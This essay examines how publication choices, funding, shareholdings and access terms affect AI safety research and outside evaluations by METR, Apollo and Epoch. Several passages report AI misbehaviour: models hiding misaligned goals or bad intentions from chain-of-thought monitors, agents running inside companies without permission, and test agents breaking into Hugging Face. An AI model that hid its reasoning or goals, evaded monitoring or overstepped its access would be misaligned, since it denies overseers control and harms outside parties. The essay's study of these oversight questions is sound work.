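|---|---|
| All | 8% |
| Half | 20% |
| A quarter | 26% |
| None | 30% |

If an organisation publishes only a quarter of its bad findings, its silence is almost worthless as reassurance, because it lowers the reader's estimate of the chance of harm only from 30% to 26%. An organisation that publishes half may consider itself fairly open, but its silence still leaves a 20% chance of harm, about two and a half times what would remain if it published them all.

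The numbers are only illustrative, and the formula makes some strong assumptions. It treats harm as all or nothing, and it assumes that the reader knows d and q and is sure that someone did the study. It also assumes that there are no false alarms, but this matters less. If studies wrongly flagged 10% of harmless products, the figure would be 9% when all bad findings are published and 26% when a quarter are.

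The formula also counts a reassuring paper as silence, since neither contains a warning. Separating the two changes the result. Suppose the organisations publish a quarter of their bad findings but 90% of their reassuring ones. They will then publish nothing about 256 products, 180 with bad findings and 76 with reassuring ones. Of those 256, 186 (about 73%) are harmful. Someone who knows that a company ran a study and usually publishes good news should therefore be quite worried if no paper appears. Companies avoid this suspicion when nobody knows about the study.

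### OpenAI's economic research team

In practice, outsiders have to estimate q from leaks and resignations. In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the economic harms of AI, such as job losses. Tom Cunningham, a member of its economic research team, had left in September, and at least one colleague had also left. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), Cunningham wrote in an internal farewell message that the team faced a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company.

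Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in a Slack memo to staff. He wrote that OpenAI should still talk about hard subjects, but that as the leading company putting AI into the world, it was "expected to take agency for the outcomes". OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024.

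In his memo, Kwon may have meant that OpenAI should publish bad news together with a plan for dealing with it, which would be reasonable and probably more useful to governments. But researchers could also take the memo to mean that they should wait to publish until the company has a good answer, which might take years for some findings. Friedlander's reply doesn't settle the matter, because a team can publish more papers while dropping the unwelcome ones.

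Cunningham saw the process from the inside, so his complaint deserves weight. However, his message reached the public through unnamed sources, and neither eWeek nor Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* identifies a paper that OpenAI blocked. Gizmodo reports that Cunningham now works at METR, and that Chatterji answers to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who is known for handling political crises. Even if Lehane behaves fairly, this reporting line is a poor arrangement, because an executive who looks after the company's reputation shouldn't oversee people whose findings may damage it.

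The economic research team had previously belonged to a group led by Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024 partly because of limits on what he could publish. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that the company was so prominent, and its work was reviewed from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on every topic he cared about. He thought some limits were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of the company's policy. But he hadn't always agreed with OpenAI's approach to review, and he said the constraints had "become too much" for him.

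*OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports the complaint but omits Brundage's partial defence of the company. That defence makes Brundage's account more credible. In the statement Meyer quotes, OpenAI praised Brundage's plans but did not address the constraints. Meyer also points out that pressure on researchers can come from outside the formal review. Altman once berated Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

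Since the dispute, OpenAI's economists have published some unwelcome results, including a finding that 18% of jobs face a high near-term risk from AI, which National Review reports in *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs*. In *The AI jobs transition framework*, OpenAI warns against both "overstating immediate disruption and understating long-run impact". In *The “How” and “Why”*, the economics team lists layoffs among its research topics and promises not to overclaim. OpenAI has brought in three outside economists part-time and supports a first group of university researchers through the Economic Research Exchange.

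The 18% figure is good evidence that OpenAI doesn't suppress all bad news about jobs. But it's weak evidence about what happened in 2025 or how many other findings remain private. It also isn't clearly bad for business, since a company that sells AI to employers may benefit if they believe AI can do a lot of their work. The Exchange could be a better check if its researchers are free to publish results that OpenAI dislikes.

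### Google DeepMind's review of papers

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had made it harder to publish research. The scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, which they said were meant to protect the company's lead in AI (The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025)). Researchers needed several approvals, and certain papers had to wait six months, according to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Other papers could not be published at all, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

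Google has a fair commercial reason to delay publishing some of its research. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind most current AI tools, but the company was slow to profit from it while competitors built businesses on the published work. Keeping a new training method secret for six months also does little to mislead the public about safety.

Delay matters more for a paper about a model's weaknesses. Even at the seven-month doubling time METR first reported, the best models' time horizons would grow by about 80% in six months. By then, many people would have moved on to a newer model.

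The most serious allegation is in Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models. If this is true, DeepMind was publishing selectively, and readers can't infer that Google's models lack a weakness because no paper reports one. The researchers said DeepMind had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Commercial advantage explains this less easily, because exposing a rival's faults would normally help Google. The company may have wanted to avoid retaliation or to keep attackers from learning about the faults, and outsiders can't tell which.

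The report is fairly strong evidence that the rules became stricter, because it draws on seven scientists. It is weaker evidence of the motive for blocking any one paper, since an author may not learn the real reason. DeepMind's safety researchers still published some unwelcome results in 2025, such as negative findings on sparse autoencoders, though a paper exposing a fault in Gemini would be a harder test of the review process.

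Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that the changes ended an era of openness. She doubted that DeepMind would now release work like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as readily as before. Her company makes AI tools for scientists, so she has her own interest in open research.

### Letting outsiders know what is missing

A study registry is a public list of preregistered studies. Medical researchers register clinical trials, so anyone can notice when a trial's results are never published. Registration would make an organisation's silence more informative. In the earlier example, even if the organisation published every bad finding, readers who thought there was only a 50% chance that anyone had studied the product would still put the chance of harm at 20% after hearing nothing. If they knew the study had taken place, that figure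 would fall to 8%.

But a registry entry can give away secrets. METR warns its staff against even confirming that they don't have access to something, because people can work out the rest by elimination. An organisation could file a sealed entry, with a public date and a description that it releases later. A sealed entry wouldn't stop a team from trying an experiment informally and registering it only if the result looked promising. Registries also suit planned tests better than exploratory research, where nobody knows at the start what they will measure.

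Organisations can also promise in advance to publish their results, before they know whether publishing will hurt them. Such a promise needs an exception for dangerous details, and someone outside the product and communications teams should decide when it applies. The promise also needs a clear deadline. Google had made a commitment on safety reporting at an international summit, but in March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as a "preview" without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. It published a six-page model card three weeks later. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) covers a letter in which the lawmakers called the delay a "failure to honour" the commitment. Google could have prevented any argument about whether a preview counts as a release by promising to publish the model card on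 the first day the public could use the model.

When an organisation can't publish, it can at least announce that it has withheld something. MIRI did this in a general way in 2020, when it warned that its public work was "unrepresentative of our research as a whole". This was honest, but it gave readers no idea how much was missing or why. An annual count would be more useful:

> We completed 40 studies this year and published 28. We withheld seven to protect partners' confidential information, three because of misuse risks and two for commercial reasons. Nine of the 12 unpublished studies had results unfavourable to a developer.

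A yearly total reveals much less than a notice about each study, although it might still reveal something if an evaluator works with only two companies. The total would also let readers estimate q, the share of bad findings that the organisation publishes, without relying on leaks. The same kind of count could cover passages that companies redact from evaluators' reports.

The organisation chooses the labels in these notices, so a manager can easily describe an embarrassing result as a misuse risk. An outside reviewer could check a random sample of the withheld studies under a confidentiality agreement. Former employees could also challenge a false label, unless they have signed a non-disparagement agreement.

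## Funding, fees and personal stakes

Money can influence a study long before anyone decides whether to publish it, even if nobody lies. A financial interest may affect how researchers design a study, how they collect, analyse and report the data, and whom they choose to work with, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Conflict of Interest (COI) Overview*.

Funding often influences research from the start, by affecting which questions are studied. If an AI developer pays for a test of whether its model helps people make a poison, but nobody pays for a test of whether it encourages gambling, the public won't learn whether it does, even if the poison study is flawless.

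A financial interest can also affect which answers people double-check. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five did not choose the most reassuring answer, that the chance was below 50%. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises this selective follow-up and points out that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it received only summaries of the conversations. But if any of the other 11 had chosen the reassuring answer because they misread the question,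 Anthropic would not have found out. A university team could make the same mistake, but Anthropic had a commercial reason to accept reassuring answers.

Money can also affect what a report leaves out. An evaluator who wants to work for a client again might truthfully report that a model failed to break into a computer network, but omit that it came within one step of succeeding if the client didn't ask how close it came.

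The best measurements of these effects come from other industries, and there is no comparable evidence for AI safety research. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices and found that those sponsored by manufacturers were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results. At that ratio, if half of the other studies favoured a product, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Yet the sponsored studies did no worse on most standard checks of method. Companies may have mainly sponsored trials of products they already expected to work, or made choices that those checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak rival. AI evaluators have fewer agreed tests and so more room for such choices, which makes some bias likely, though its size is unknown.

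### Apollo's fees and METR's donations

Apollo Research and METR both assess frontier developers, but they have opposite rules about taking developers' money.

| | Apollo Research | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for assessing a developer | Generally asks for a market rate, which can't depend on the outcome | Takes none |
| Other money from developers | Refuses separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate | Has taken no funding from AI companies, and can't accept donations made by or at the direction of frontier-company employees |
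| Staff with a financial interest | Takes them off that evaluation | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest in its reports |
| Free use of models | Has published no rule | Accepts a significant amount |

Apollo defends its fees by comparing evaluation with larger, well-established industries, where people expect to pay for such work. Charging also means the company creating a risk pays to have it examined. An evaluator with paying clients can grow with demand, without competing with other charities for grants. Apollo refuses any work that would misrepresent its results, and it does not rule out other arrangements once the field has matured.

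Apollo's rules keep each fee independent of the results, but they can't remove the hope of another contract. If an evaluator has four clients that pay equal amounts and one leaves because it dislikes a report, the evaluator loses a quarter of its income, even though no contract linked payment to results.

Apollo's plan to sell safety products creates a different problem. Worried customers buy more protection against misbehaving AI, so Apollo could gain from making a model sound more dangerous than it is. It might also hesitate to criticise a developer that bought its products. Its published rules restrict grants and investments from the organisations it evaluates, but they don't cover product sales. They also don't address investors who hold shares in AI developers. Apollo has published only some details of its policy, so it may have internal rules for these cases. It should publish any such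 rules before product sales become an important source of income.

In an earlier appeal for funds, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all donations from employees of AI companies. Its current rule also covers donations made "at the direction of" an employee, because otherwise an employee could ask a charitable fund to send the money.

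Developers do still give METR free tokens, the units of text by which companies measure and charge for the use of their models. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR's *Featured Research* labels each assessment by whether a company was involved, and 19 of the 22 were partnerships. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR could tell readers more by publishing the approximate retail value of each company's tokens. MIT (2017) does something similar for its researchers' conflicts of interest, adding together the pay, sponsored travel and shares that a person receives from one company.

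METR criticised the staff survey even though Anthropic could have vetoed the review, which is some evidence that free tokens haven't secured its approval. But METR agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of credible reports that the model had automated a risky field of science during months of public use. Rejecting a conclusion that Anthropic needed would be stronger evidence of METR's independence.

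Most people who give money to AI safety believe that AI is dangerous, so a frightening result may help an organisation raise funds. METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down went against this financial interest, but METR still put it in the title of its graph.

METR's rules are better for judging whether a powerful model is safe, because a developer can't reward METR with a bigger contract. But donations may not pay for as many evaluators as the field needs. Anthropic plans to pay the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

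An experiment on pollution supports Anthropic's view. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the firms that audited their emissions. For a randomly chosen group of factories, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other people to recheck some of the readings (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met a pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the pooled payment. But AI developers could copy the whole package by paying into a common fund and letting an independent body choose their evaluators.

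### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of new and very difficult maths problems. The problems were unpublished, so models couldn't have learned the answers from the internet. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had solved about 25% of them. The previous best was 2%. Until that day, the public didn't know that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

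Many of the people who wrote the problems didn't know about OpenAI's role either. A contractor for Epoch complained about this in a January 2025 LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* repeats the post's claim that more than 60 mathematicians were still unaware after the o3 announcement. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most reportedly believed that only Epoch would use their work.

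Epoch AI wrote in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see both the problems and the solutions, except for a planned set of 50. Epoch could test any company's models on the benchmark, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November launch but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. It then disclosed the partnership but didn't say that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to them.

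Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. The contract explains why Epoch said nothing in public. But by Epoch's own account, it was allowed to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and many of them didn't know. Epoch denied these mathematicians the chance to decide whether to help with that knowledge, and some might have refused.

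Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and there is no good evidence that it did. Access can still help a developer in a less obvious way. Suppose a company has ten versions of a model, each of which would solve 20% of such problems on average. On a 300-problem test, luck alone gives each score a standard error of

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 300) ≈ 2.3 percentage points.

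If the errors are independent, the best of ten scores will on average be about 1.54 standard errors too high, or 3.6 points. A company that tests all ten and announces the best score will therefore report nearly 24%. Selection of this kind could have raised o3's score a little, but it couldn't have turned 2% into 25%, as training on the answers could.

The 50 reserved problems were meant to settle the question, since OpenAI would see them without their solutions. Besiroglu mentioned this set in his first reply to the post, but Epoch was still developing it. The Decoder reports that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's score was accurate but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. With only 50 problems, a score of 25% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. A test this small would probably reveal a model that had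 memorised the answers, but it would not detect an advantage of three or four points.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly from the outset. It also began contacting the mathematicians individually. These are the right changes, but an organisation that measures AI progress should have refused the secrecy clause. OpenAI's money may well have made the benchmark possible, but readers could have taken the funding into account if they had known about it in November.

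### Reliance on a few donors

Research non-profits can avoid developers' money and still depend heavily on one source. MIRI, for example, got about 68% of its 2020 funding from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder. Coefficient Giving's share of all spending on AI safety is hard to estimate, partly because developers don't publish full budgets for their own safety teams.

A non-profit that loses a tenth of its income can delay hiring, but one that loses 68% may have to close. Managers who depend that heavily on one funder can work out which proposals are safest for their funding without being told. People in a small field also tend to defer to funders' opinions. Because so many groups apply to the same main funder, questions it finds uninteresting may go unstudied across the field.

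METR has a broader funding base. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Its named supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts, which also fund work outside AI. Having many donors helps less if they all rely on the same advisers. Infobae notes that several of METR's main funders have links to effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to give where they think they can do the most good.

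Coefficient Giving also has ties to Anthropic. One of its co-founders, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving's main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple moved an Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, and Forbes later put that stake at up to 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% would be worth about $7.7 billion. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* gives these figures and the replies that follow. Moskovitz said the shares were entirely in the couple's foundation, with "no personal benefit". Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the shares had not literally gone to his organisation.

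Moskovitz's answer addresses personal enrichment but not the whole conflict of interest. If Anthropic's shares rise, his foundation has more to give to causes he cares about, and he could reasonably want that as much as money for himself.

In the viral post that Protos describes, Kevin Bass goes much further, alleging that Moskovitz's Anthropic wealth pays for METR and so compromises its reviews of Anthropic. Protos did not check the allegation. METR's published list of supporters doesn't include Moskovitz, his foundation or Coefficient Giving, though the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds, which combine money from many donors. METR's rules apply only to the person or company giving the money, so they don't stop a foundation that owns AI shares from donating. METR could close much of this gap by asking large donors to declare such holdings.

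Donations from Anthropic's staff could soon far exceed these sums. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that its co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars. At the May valuation, 0.1% of Anthropic would be worth $965 million, more than 13 times what METR raised in six months.

Non-profits have good reasons to accept this money. Many useful projects have no other funder, and someone who joined Anthropic because they worry about AI may choose grants well. But a non-profit that hopes for such a gift has a reason to avoid offending Anthropic, even years before any money arrives. It may also become wary of recommending rules that would reduce the company's value. METR's ban protects it from these pressures, but METR will forgo more money as the potential donations grow.

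Donors could reduce the problem by selling their shares and giving the cash to an independent fund that chooses the recipients. The grants would no longer rise and fall with Anthropic's share price, and no researcher would need to please a particular employee. Evaluators that assess Anthropic should probably still refuse such grants, because the public is unlikely to trust a favourable report paid for with Anthropic wealth, even if the money passed through several intermediaries.

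### Shares held by safety researchers

Company safety staff face the same conflict more directly. Suppose a researcher owns $3 million of their employer's shares and finds a fault in a new model. Reporting it would delay the model and cut the company's value by 2%, costing the researcher $60,000. Most would probably still report a clear danger. The money is more likely to matter in a borderline case, where they could run one more test or decide that the model is safe enough.

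Owning shares in an AI company can also encourage researchers to be cautious, since a disaster could cost the company far more than a delay. But this works only for harms that would hurt the company before the researcher sells. Shares give researchers little reason to worry about damage that falls on other people or that nobody could trace back to the model.

Some employees defend owning shares by saying that the effect on their judgement is small and that they can do a lot of good by giving the money away. They may be right, but outsiders can't check, and people are poor judges of their own bias. A binding promise to donate the shares would be more convincing, though the researcher would still hope for a high price, as Moskovitz's foundation presumably does.

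A developer would struggle to copy Apollo's rule of removing anyone with a financial interest, because the rule would exclude most of the staff who know the model well. Paying safety researchers less would be worse, since some would move to teams that make models more powerful. A developer could instead give the few people who approve its risk assessments cash equal to the full value of the shares they would have received. They would still depend on the company for their salaries, but a delayed launch would no longer reduce their savings.

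### Moving between developers and evaluators

Evaluators hire many people from the companies they assess. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and Infobae reports that her staff includes former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These people know how models are trained and which questions a company would rather avoid. METR offers base salaries competitive with those at top AI companies, according to its *Careers* page, partly because it needs people with this experience.

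Staff who used to work for AI developers may still have friends at their old company and own shares in it. They may also hope to return, since developers are among the few employers that want their skills. An evaluator who expects to apply for a job at OpenAI next year has a reason to soften their criticism of its models, even if they own no shares.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts people from those companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) praises METR's candour but argues that many of these ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing a company. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest.

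Gyges concludes that METR isn't meaningfully independent of Anthropic. That is too strong, since METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence, but the comparison with accountants is a good one. The ties may also become closer, because Anthropic has given six METR researchers office space, company laptops and access to internal tools, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes. People who share an office for months usually become friends, which makes it harder for them to write damning reports about each other's work.

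The field is so small that barring everyone with a social connection to the company being assessed would leave very few qualified evaluators. METR could apply the accountants' standard only to the people who write an assessment, and let colleagues with close ties to the company answer technical questions. The rule should also cover the writers' partners. Carnegie Mellon, for instance, counts the financial interests of a researcher's spouse, domestic partner and dependent children.

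CHIRON's *"Soft" Conflicts of Interest* (2025), a discussion guide on research ethics from outside AI, notes that some writers count strong personal beliefs as a conflict of interest, while many social scientists doubt that a researcher can be neutral at all. An evaluator who fears AI may look harder for faults, which is useful as long as they also report the tests the model passes. A planned job move is easier to deal with than a strong opinion, because it has a date and a named company. Staff could declare any talks about a job with a developer and stay off assessments of that developer's models until the talks end.

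## Outside evaluators and control over their reports

An outside evaluator can depend on a developer even if it refuses the developer's money, because only the developer can provide an unreleased model or the records of how staff use it. The developer also usually has some say over what the evaluator may publish. Readers of an outside report therefore need to know who chose the questions, what the evaluators saw and who could change the text.

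### From agreement to publication

The terms differ from one evaluation to the next, but most pass through the same stages.

| Stage | What happens | Who can stop or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The two sides agree on the questions, dates and confidentiality terms | Either side can walk away, and the company can rule questions out |
| Access | The company provides models, documents and staff to interview | The company |
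| Testing | The evaluator runs experiments and asks for more data | The company, by refusing data or time |
| Private report | The evaluator sends its findings and the company points out errors | The evaluator decides its conclusions, but some agreements let the company withdraw |
| Redaction | The company removes confidential information | The company, though the evaluator can object |
| Public report | The evaluator publishes | The evaluator, and also the company if it has a right of approval |

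A right to redact lets a company remove its secrets from a report, whereas a right to approve lets it block the report because it dislikes the conclusion. The difference shrinks if the company may redact anything "non-public", since that covers almost everything an evaluator learns inside the company. For example, an evaluator might find that a company's monitoring software misses a third of its AI agents' attempts to cheat. The company could fairly call that figure confidential because attackers could use it, but it is also the figure the public most needs. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this kind of overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

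The evaluator also has to think about future assessments. If it hopes to assess a company ten more times, and one harsh remark has a 5% chance of ending the relationship, making the remark loses it half an assessment on average (0.05 × 10). It therefore has a strong reason to leave out a harsh remark that doesn't affect the main conclusion, even if nobody at the company makes a threat. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Evaluators have some protection, because a company that drops a respected one after a critical report will look bad. But the company can still hire a replacement, and an evaluator that loses access to OpenAI has no equivalent company to turn to.

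### What METR's reviews changed

In 2024, METR declined to call its early pilot evaluations audits. The pilots had given METR limited evidence and no right to publish it. While still part of the Alignment Research Center, METR had tested early versions of GPT-4, but it couldn't fine-tune them (train them further for a particular job). It also had no access to the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. The tests therefore couldn't establish what the released model could do.

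By October 2025, METR could report on what OpenAI had done with its advice. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests of gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model for harmful uses to estimate the worst that other people could do with it. METR examined the test methods but not whether OpenAI should release the model, and OpenAI asked only for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days.

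METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight. OpenAI fully carried out five of the six that METR considered most urgent. Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests, so the ProtocolQA result could determine whether OpenAI classified a model as highly capable. OpenAI reran the test after fixing faults that had inflated the scores, and added procedures with deliberate errors to the training data.

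The sixth urgent recommendation was to publish clear criteria for that classification. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but didn't share them. Private preregistration may help OpenAI's staff to be consistent, but outsiders can't check whether the thresholds changed after the results came in.

OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post and asked for one material change, in the discussion of this same recommendation. METR had mentioned differences between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version, and OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. METR removed the reference, disclosed the removal, and said its conclusions were unchanged. Readers still lost detail about the one urgent request that OpenAI hadn't fully met.

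METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. One was that Anthropic hadn't penalised the model during training for writing about bad intentions in its chain of thought. Such a penalty might teach a model to leave those intentions out of its written reasoning and act on them anyway.

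Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is the best example of METR's work correcting a fact that an ordinary reader could not have questioned. METR also got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers, to check for misrepresentation. It had done only one interview by the time it published, so this check was much weaker than it could have been.

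The first version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. Anthropic was allowed to review the text for confidential information but changed nothing. The main remaining disagreement was about what a model can do without writing down its reasoning. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that recognising a test, or keeping quiet about a bad goal, might be simple enough to need no written reasoning. If so, good behaviour in Anthropic's tests would be less reassuring. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because the model's abilities were limited.

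That argument weakened as the models improved. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR rated itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. It also objected that Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on the model's ability to work alone was a small staff survey. METR accepted the report's overall conclusion, but said its confidence came partly from the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

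METR's May review of automated research also depended on evidence from after the release. Without it, METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion. Such evidence is a reasonable basis for judging a model already in use, but it can't help anyone decide whether to release the next one.

METR also read all five passages that Anthropic redacted from the Opus 4.6 report. It thought the redactions were justified overall, though Anthropic could have published some information from one of them. Anthropic had labelled one passage as intellectual property when, in METR's view, it was only commercially sensitive. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published the other things it told METR privately. For example, Anthropic told METR that an experiment on the model's ability to carry out a hidden task unnoticed had methodological problems, so the model had probably done worse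 than reported. METR mentioned this in its review and became slightly more suspicious of the other experiments.

Anthropic planned to correct both of its 2026 reports after METR commented, so METR published two reviews of each. It recommended the reviews of the versions it first received. In the original review of automated research, METR criticised Anthropic for counting a missing survey answer as a "no", an error in Anthropic's favour. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drops that criticism because Anthropic was expected to fix the mistake, but still faults the argument for overlooking how much AI might speed up research before automating it fully. Readers who had only the updated review wouldn't have known about the error.

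### Four companies and the Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered companies instead of single models. METR examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but couldn't make such an operation hard to shut down. A review tied to a product launch could miss this risk, because companies use their best models internally before releasing them.

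Each company gave METR access to its best internal models and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR left the rest out of the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made small changes for accuracy, but the companies had no right to approve the text.

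This improved on the gpt-oss review, but it didn't become METR's normal arrangement. A month later, METR again needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR also gave the companies some important concessions:

- Any company could leave without the public being told, up to the point when it approved the release of its non-public information.
- The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
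- METR set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, because it wanted to keep good relationships with the companies.
- It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant".
- It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

METR disclosed all this in a footnote to its executive summary, where a hurried reader could easily miss it. METR stood by its conclusions but wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

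### Whether disclosure repairs the limits

Disclosure helps when it lets readers correct for a problem, and some of these problems are easier to correct for than others.

Telling readers that companies were free to leave a study does little about silent exits. If six companies joined and the two with the worst safeguards left, the report would describe four fairly well-run companies, and every sentence in it could be true. Readers could be suspicious, but they couldn't tell whether any companies had left, or how many. There is no evidence that anyone left METR's pilot, but there would be none if a company had left silently.

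METR could largely solve the problem of undisclosed withdrawals by announcing at the start which companies had joined. Failing that, it could publish how many began and how many finished. Some companies might then refuse to take part, but their absence would at least be visible. Letting companies withdraw without disclosure was perhaps reasonable to get four competitors into a first attempt, but METR has less reason to offer this again now that all four have been through the process. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

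Disclosure works better for redactions, because METR read the hidden material and vouched for the text that remained. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, and it admitted that deciding what was relevant was subjective. It also said the companies had removed some interesting details that supported its main claims. A second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality terms, could read the redacted passages and say whether it agreed with METR.

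The missing unflattering claims are harder to assess. Careful researchers routinely leave out weak claims, so the omissions matter only if METR kept flattering claims that were equally weak. An evaluator with five inconclusive observations in a company's favour and five against might drop three of the unfavourable ones to avoid a dispute, leaving readers with five good signs and two bad ones. Readers can tell from METR's admission which way its report might lean, but not how far. METR could remove this bias by applying the same standard of evidence to praise and criticism, and asking a colleague who never deals with the companies to enforce it.

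Disclosure does not make up for the lack of comparisons between companies. If one company monitored its agents much less carefully than the other three, customers and governments would want to know which one, and naming it would give it a strong reason to improve.

People who come across the findings elsewhere are even less likely to see the warnings. In its progress report for supporters, METR called the study "the most rigorous independent assessment" to date of catastrophic risks from AI development, but did not mention the silent exits or the companies' right to redact. METR may be right about the comparison with earlier work, but its own rule is to give the most accurate description it can at every length, and it could have mentioned both facts in one more sentence.

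### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of this work in unusual detail, including the dates on which drafts were exchanged.

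The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled ones that METR had proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. This was a fair question, since some of the tasks were impossible, but OpenAI also stood to benefit if the test was found partly to blame.

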